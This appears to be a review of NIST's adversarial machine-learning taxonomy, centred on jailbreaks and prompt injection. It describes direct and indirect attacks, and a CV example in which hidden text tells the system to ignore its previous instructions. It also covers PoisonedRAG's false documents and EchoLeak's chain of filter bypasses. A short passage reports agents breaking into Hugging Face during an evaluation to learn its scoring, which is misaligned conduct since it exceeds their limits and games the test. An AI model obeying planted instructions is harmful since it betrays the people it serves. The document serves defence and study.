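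The 2025 NIST report follows Willison's usage more closely than the 2023 edition did. It defines prompt injection almost as he does and no longer treats every jailbreak as an injection. Real Python, a site for programmers, now defines prompt injection in nearly the same words as NIST. NIST also separates attacks by the primary user from those by a third party. This distinction matters in practice because a company can ban a hostile user, but in an indirect attack the user is often the victim.

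### Mitigations by life-cycle stage

The 2023 edition listed three kinds of defence against direct attacks: training, careful prompt formatting and detection. The 2025 edition lists more and arranges them by the stage at which a developer can apply them.

During training, developers can teach a model to refuse harmful requests and train it on known attacks. Before release, they can test it with automated tools, hire expert red teamers and pay outsiders who report weaknesses. Vassilev and colleagues caution that such tests may understate what an attacker with more time, money or luck could achieve. They also recommend testing after release, because results go out of date when new attacks appear or the model changes.

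Most of the listed defenses apply during deployment. Developers can mark the user's text with tags to set it apart from their own instructions, or paraphrase it before the model reads it. They can run several slightly altered copies of a prompt and combine the answers, which requires extra queries and may lower quality. A second model can screen inputs and outputs for harmful content, but attackers can target it too, and it may fail on the same inputs as the model it protects. A provider can compare each output with the system prompt to catch prompt theft, though nobody has rigorously proved that this works.

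Providers can also monitor and restrict users of a deployed system by keeping logs, banning accounts used to attack it, limiting the number of queries and withholding details that help some optimization attacks, such as word probabilities. These measures can hinder legitimate users.

### How vulnerable models remain

Despite these defences, Vassilev and colleagues judged in March 2025 that current models "remain highly vulnerable" to direct attacks. The UK institute had used the same words in 2024. Cybersecurity Dive reported that basic jailbreaks worked on every model the institute tested that year, and that some models produced harmful answers without any attack.

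Later tests support the judgement but show much more variation than the phrase suggests. By December 2025, UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of malicious request, for every system whose safeguards it had tested. But the effort required had changed between two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the safeguards against biological misuse on one and more than 7 hours on the other.

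This progress was uneven. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by NIST report co-author Davies (2025), reports that biological misuse took about 5 hours to unlock, while other harmful content took 10 minutes, and that open models were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. More capable models were not reliably safer. In data from a public attack competition, a model's score on a standard science test explained only about a tenth of the variation in its resistance to attack (R² = 0.097). UK AISI attributes the differences mostly to how much work each company puts into its defences.

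Even strong defences have not lasted. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, and the costs differed more than a hundredfold. FAR.AI jailbroke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000.

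That figure is a minimum for the attacks FAR.AI ran, and it does not mean the two models are secure. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* describes a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. It also reports that an alleged jailbreak limited to cyber tasks led the US government to shut down access to Claude Fable 5 days after launch.

Willison summarises an October 2025 paper in which fourteen researchers, some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most had originally been reported to stop almost all attacks. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. The twelve included prompt formatting, extra training and filtering models, all of which appear in NIST's list.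 Stopping a fixed set of old attacks is therefore little evidence that a defence will stop new ones.

"Highly vulnerable" is still fair if it means that a determined expert will probably succeed. But it covers both a model that an expert can break in ten minutes and one that takes a working day, so a company choosing between them needs an estimate of the time or cost of an attack. Most of these figures measure jailbreaks, so they are weaker evidence about theft of system prompts or misuse of tools.

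### Designing for malicious output

Because the defences are unreliable, Vassilev and colleagues extend their advice about poisoned models to direct attacks. Developers should assume that malicious users will get malicious output, and design the system accordingly. The financial assistant's developer would keep secrets out of the system prompt and give the database tool read-only access to records the user is allowed to see. A user who extracted the prompt would learn little, and the command to falsify the records would fail whatever the model wrote. HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)* quotes similar advice from the leaders of OWASP's 2026 list, to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled".

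This approach does not prevent the phishing email, because the attacker wants the text itself, which database permissions cannot withhold. For misuse, NIST AI 100-2 E2025 suggests removing harmful material from the training data, making a trained model "unlearn" it, or watermarking outputs so that others can trace them. However, a model trained on cleaned data may be worse at recognising harmful content, researchers have recovered supposedly unlearned data, and no watermark withstands every attack.

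They also look beyond the developer, for instance to defenders who use AI to find and fix software flaws before attackers find them. Safeguards can give defenders time for that work even if the safeguards eventually fail. UK AISI describes an "adaptation buffer", the period between when defenders learn of a dangerous capability and when malicious users can readily exploit it. Strong defences on the most capable and widely used systems lengthen that period, but cheaper models with weaker safeguards eventually gain the same capability.

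## Indirect prompt injection, in document retrieval and in agents

Indirect prompt injection reaches a model through the material it reads, rather than through what the user types, as in a direct attack. For example, a recruiter might ask an AI system to score CVs, and one applicant might have hidden a line in their CV telling the system to ignore its previous instructions and approve them for interview. If the system follows that instruction, the applicant has controlled it without having access to it, and the recruiter is the victim. The example comes from *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC).

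The attack works because data and instructions share a channel. The application joins the CV to the system prompt and the recruiter's request, and nothing inside the model enforces a boundary between them. The attacker needs only resource control, which here means writing one document that the system will read.

### Availability, integrity and privacy

An outsider can attack availability by planting text on a web page to tell a search chatbot that it is not permitted to use its search function. When the chatbot retrieves the page, it stops searching and the user loses the product's main feature. Other injections slow the system down. In the 2023 edition, Vassilev and colleagues note that slowing a predictive model usually took "sponge" inputs, which attackers had to optimise to waste computation, whereas an attacker can tell a language model to do something lengthy first. They also point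 out that the disruption comes from a retrieved resource rather than a registered user, so the provider may have no account to ban.

In an integrity attack, the planted text might make a chatbot summarise a source wrongly, so that its answer contradicts the page it cites. Vassilev and colleagues warn that such changes can be too subtle for the user to notice. In a privacy attack, an email could instruct the assistant built into an email program to forward certain messages to the attacker. Planted text could also make a chatbot persuade the user to reveal their name, then send the name to the attacker inside a web address.

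All the availability examples in the 2025 edition, and many of the others, come from one early study by Greshake and colleagues, who tested attacks on chatbots such as Microsoft's Bing Chat. The examples show what attacks are possible, but they are weak evidence of how often those attacks succeed against current products.

Attackers can also hide an injection from human readers. They can put it in an invisible part of a page, encode it and ask the model to decode it, or plant a short instruction that sends the model to a second page containing the rest. Neural Exec uses automated search to find strings that make a model carry out the text around them. These strings can still work even if a RAG system splits documents into pieces and filters them.

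### Where the abuse examples went

The 2023 edition listed abuse as a fourth attacker goal for indirect injection and gave it the most examples, including phishing, fraudulent websites recommended as trustworthy, links to malware, and messages that spread themselves. The 2025 edition moved most of these to integrity. Spoofed log-in pages and malware downloads are now examples of what an attacker can do with a hijacked chatbot. The self-spreading message became an integrity technique, in which a malicious email tells the victim's email assistant to send similar emails to everyone in the contact list. The 2025 edition omits an experiment in which Bing Chat denied that Albert Einstein had won a Nobel Prize.

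The change removed some duplication, because the 2023 edition had listed wrong summaries and disinformation under both integrity and abuse. But it also blurred a useful distinction. In 2023, Vassilev and colleagues reserved integrity for attacks on the model's main task, such as summarising, and wrote that injections more commonly made a model perform a malicious side task. The 2025 edition still describes its integrity techniques as manipulating "the primary task", but these include the self-spreading email, which is plainly a side task.

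NIST AI 100-2 E2025 states that indirect prompt injection can serve "at least three" attacker goals, while the 2023 edition listed four. The number probably changed because misuse enablement, which replaced abuse, means getting past the owner's restrictions, and it is usually the user who wants to do that. The phrase "at least" leaves room for misuse enablement, which appears under indirect injection in the diagram but not in the index.

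If a user puts a jailbreak on their own web page and asks a chatbot to summarise the page, this counts as indirect injection under the glossary, which defines the term by resource control, but not under the body of the report, which says that a third party mounts these attacks rather than the primary user. The glossary's definition is safer to use because an investigator can usually establish how the text reached the model before finding out who wrote it.

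### False documents in a RAG system

An attacker who can add documents to a RAG system's store can influence its answers. The best-known demonstration is PoisonedRAG, from early 2024, which NIST AI 100-2 E2025 cites among the integrity techniques. In it, Zou and colleagues chose a question and a false answer, then wrote short texts designed so that the system would retrieve them when someone asked the question and the model would give the false answer after reading them.

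Each text therefore had two parts. In the version of the attack that needed no inside knowledge of the retrieval software, the first part was the question itself, which made the text look highly relevant. The second was a passage, written by a language model, that supported the false answer. With five such texts per question in databases of millions of texts, the attack produced the false answer about 90% of the time.

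The models in that experiment are long out of date, so the figure is not an estimate for current products. But a later attack, Phantom, which the NIST report also cites, needed only one specially optimised document and served several different aims.

PoisonedRAG is an unusual example of prompt injection because its texts need not contain any instructions. They can simply contain false information, which the model uses like any other retrieved passage. The glossary's definition of prompt injection still covers this, since it requires only that untrusted input be joined to a more trusted prompt. But a filter that looks for instructions in retrieved documents would miss such texts, so it would defend against only part of NISTAML.015.

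Deleting the false documents ends the attack, provided someone can find them.

### EchoLeak, a worked case

TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* describes Microsoft 365 Copilot as an office assistant that can draw on a user's emails, OneDrive files, Teams chats and SharePoint documents. In January 2025 the security firm Aim reported a flaw that let an outsider steal such data with a single email. Aim named the flaw EchoLeak, and it is listed in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-32711. SecurityWeek's *'EchoLeak' AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* reported that Microsoft published an advisory in June and rated the flaw critical. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) gives its severity as 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft fixed it without customers having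 to do anything, and there was no evidence that anyone had exploited it maliciously.

Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* describes the attack as a chain of bypasses. The email had to get past a Microsoft classifier built to detect prompt injection. When the user later asked Copilot a related question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal material. The instructions planted in the email then made Copilot put sensitive data into the web address of an image, using a link format that Microsoft's link filter missed. The user's browser automatically requested the image through a Teams service that Microsoft's security policy allowed, and that request delivered the data to the attacker. The reports call this a "zero-click" attack because the user never had to open the email or click on anything.

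In NIST's scheme, EchoLeak comes out as follows:

| Dimension | Classification |
|---|---|
| System | GenAI, with retrieval from connected sources |
| Stage | Deployment |
| Goal | Privacy compromise |
| Capability | Resource control, through an email |
| Knowledge | Closest to black-box |
| Identifiers | NISTAML.015 (indirect prompt injection), NISTAML.039 (compromising connected resources) |

The classification is easy except for code .036, which covers leaking information from user interactions. That code does not fit the theft itself, because nobody persuaded the user to reveal anything, but the NIST report uses it when discussing how automatically loaded images can send stolen data out. An analyst who searched by how the data got out would therefore arrive at a different code from one who searched by where it came from.

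"Resource control" also required less here than the term suggests. Anyone who can email an employee can place text where the assistant may read it, so the attacker did not have to break into a document store or alter a web page.

The codes don't cover the weaknesses in link filtering and the browser's security policy, which belong to ordinary web security. Fixing either could have stopped the attack. Willison (2025) offers a more useful diagnosis for a designer. He calls EchoLeak an instance of the "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send data out. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft, whatever the email contains.

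### Agents

The section on agents in NIST AI 100-2 E2025 is half a page long and has no identifier of its own. It mentions that agents may have memory and planning but does not describe attacks on either.

Two months before the report came out, the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published tests of agent hijacking, its name for indirect injections that make an agent take harmful actions. The tests in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* used AgentDojo, a framework that simulates four settings: an office workspace, travel booking, Slack and banking. In each scenario, the agent receives a legitimate task and has to read data that contains an injection. The attack succeeds if the agent carries out the injected task.

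The agent ran on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then among the models most resistant to these attacks. The strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time. Testers from the US and UK institutes then used some of the workspace tasks to develop new attacks against this model, and tried them on workspace tasks they had held back. The success rate rose to 81%. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, so an attacker may not need to know much about the environment.

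CAISI also tested five injected tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom for them. The attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average after one attempt and 80% after 25. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of 25 would almost always have succeeded, so the agent must have resisted some of the attacks consistently. The averages also don't show how the attacks differed in harm. The injection that downloaded and ran a malicious script was highly successful and among the most dangerous, because it could enable further attacks. NIST's five dimensions don't record how many attempts an attacker can make or how much damage a successful attack would do.

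The model in those tests has long been superseded, but newer models are still vulnerable. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, published about a year later, reports more than 250,000 attack attempts by over 400 people against 13 leading models. Every model failed at least once, though some failed far more often. Attacks that worked on the more robust models tended to work on the weaker ones too, but not the other way round. A company can therefore learn more from attacks that worked on a strong model than from a public list of old attacks.

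Later classifications cover agents in more detail. OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications, from December 2025, has separate entries for tool misuse, memory poisoning and insecure communication between agents. MITRE's ATLAS catalogue added techniques for poisoning an agent's memory and for sending data out through its tools. NIST's existing classes can describe how such attacks begin, usually with an injection, but they can't be used to record that an instruction saved in an agent's memory may still be working weeks later, after the original web page has gone.

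In its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), CAISI asked developers and researchers about threats specific to multi-agent systems and ways to undo an agent's unwanted actions. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement among respondents that agents bring new threats and that established security practice still applies but needs adapting. This is a stronger position than that of NIST AI 100-2 E2025, whose half page on agents treats them mainly as a setting where familiar attacks do more damage.

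CAISI also lists the risk that a model nobody has compromised may still act against security. NIST AI 100-2 excludes this risk. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR (August 2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 700 agents took part, apparently mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. The break-in falls outside NIST's taxonomy because no attacker was behind the agents. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) covers such cases as "control incidents" and excludes actions caused by prompt injection or a deliberate backdoor.

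### Mitigations

Some defences try to make the model itself treat untrusted text differently. Developers can train it to follow a hierarchy of instructions, in which the system prompt outranks the user and both outrank a retrieved document. They can also fine-tune a model for a single task, which leaves it less able to follow other instructions. Tags can mark retrieved text, just as they can mark a user's input, and David C cites Microsoft research showing that this makes injection harder.

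Filters and detectors are meant to catch the injection before the model acts on it. David C is wary of filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. EchoLeak's email, for example, passed a classifier built to catch such injections. David C thinks logs are more promising, because attackers usually have to refine an attack and their failed tool calls may reveal them.

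The 2023 edition listed only these kinds of defence for indirect injection. Vassilev and colleagues advise designing applications on the assumption that a model's output may be malicious, and in 2025 they extended this advice to indirect injection. One way to do this is to use several models with different permissions, so that the model that reads strangers' emails cannot also send files. David C relays a rule from an online discussion, that a model processing a party's information should have only that party's privileges. Under that rule, Copilot would have lost access to internal documents once it read the outsider's email, which would also have made it less useful for questions that need both.

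CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in the same month as the NIST report, is a more elaborate version of this idea. A privileged model receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted material and extracts items such as a date or an email address. Ordinary software then runs the program, tracks where each item came from, and blocks any step that breaks a set policy, such as sending a confidential file to an address found in an outsider's email.

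CaMeL generates the program before reading any untrusted material, so an injection cannot add steps to it. On AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with this protection, compared with 84% for an undefended system. That reduction is small enough for many uses, though somebody has to write and maintain the policies. However, the quarantined model can still pass on a false answer from a PoisonedRAG document, and the program will deliver it to the user.

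### The comparison with SQL injection

Vassilev and colleagues liken the shared channel to the flaw behind SQL injection. David C argued in December 2025 that the comparison is dangerous. A database engine handles commands and data differently, so developers can stop SQL injection with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the engine never runs user input as a command. A language model makes no such distinction. Developers who expect an equivalent fix may connect a model to powerful tools and wait for a patch that never comes. He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy", a trusted component that an outsider can always trick into using its privileges on their behalf.

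The best reply is that NIST is comparing causes, not remedies. It makes the comparison in one parenthesis, and the same report says that no current mitigation fully protects against indirect injection and advises designers to plan for it. CaMeL also suggests that the comparison has some practical value, because it fixes the program before the data arrives, much as a parameterised query does. But it does this with software around the model, which supports David C's view that the model itself will stay confusable. His warning is worth adding to the next edition, since readers who remember only the comparison will draw the wrong lesson from it.

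### Jailbreaks that arrive indirectly

The glossary defines a jailbreak as a direct prompting attack, which means a third party cannot carry one out through a document. But the section on indirect injection lists "Jailbreaking" as a technique, and describes an attacker who uses a jailbreak to replace the system prompt with their own instructions. If a web page switched off a chatbot's refusals, an incident report could call the attack a jailbreak under the indirect injection section, but not under the glossary.

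The passage can reasonably be read as saying only that attackers borrow methods from direct attacks, since it calls their techniques "similar to" those. But it then uses the word "jailbreak" itself, marked as a glossary term. Defining a jailbreak by its purpose alone, whether the attack is direct or indirect, would remove the contradiction and fit the diagram.

Vassilev and colleagues could make both changes in the successor to NIST AI 100-2 E2025. They released a public draft of it on 9 November 2026, under the new number SP 2400-102 E2026, and NIST is accepting comments until 18 December.
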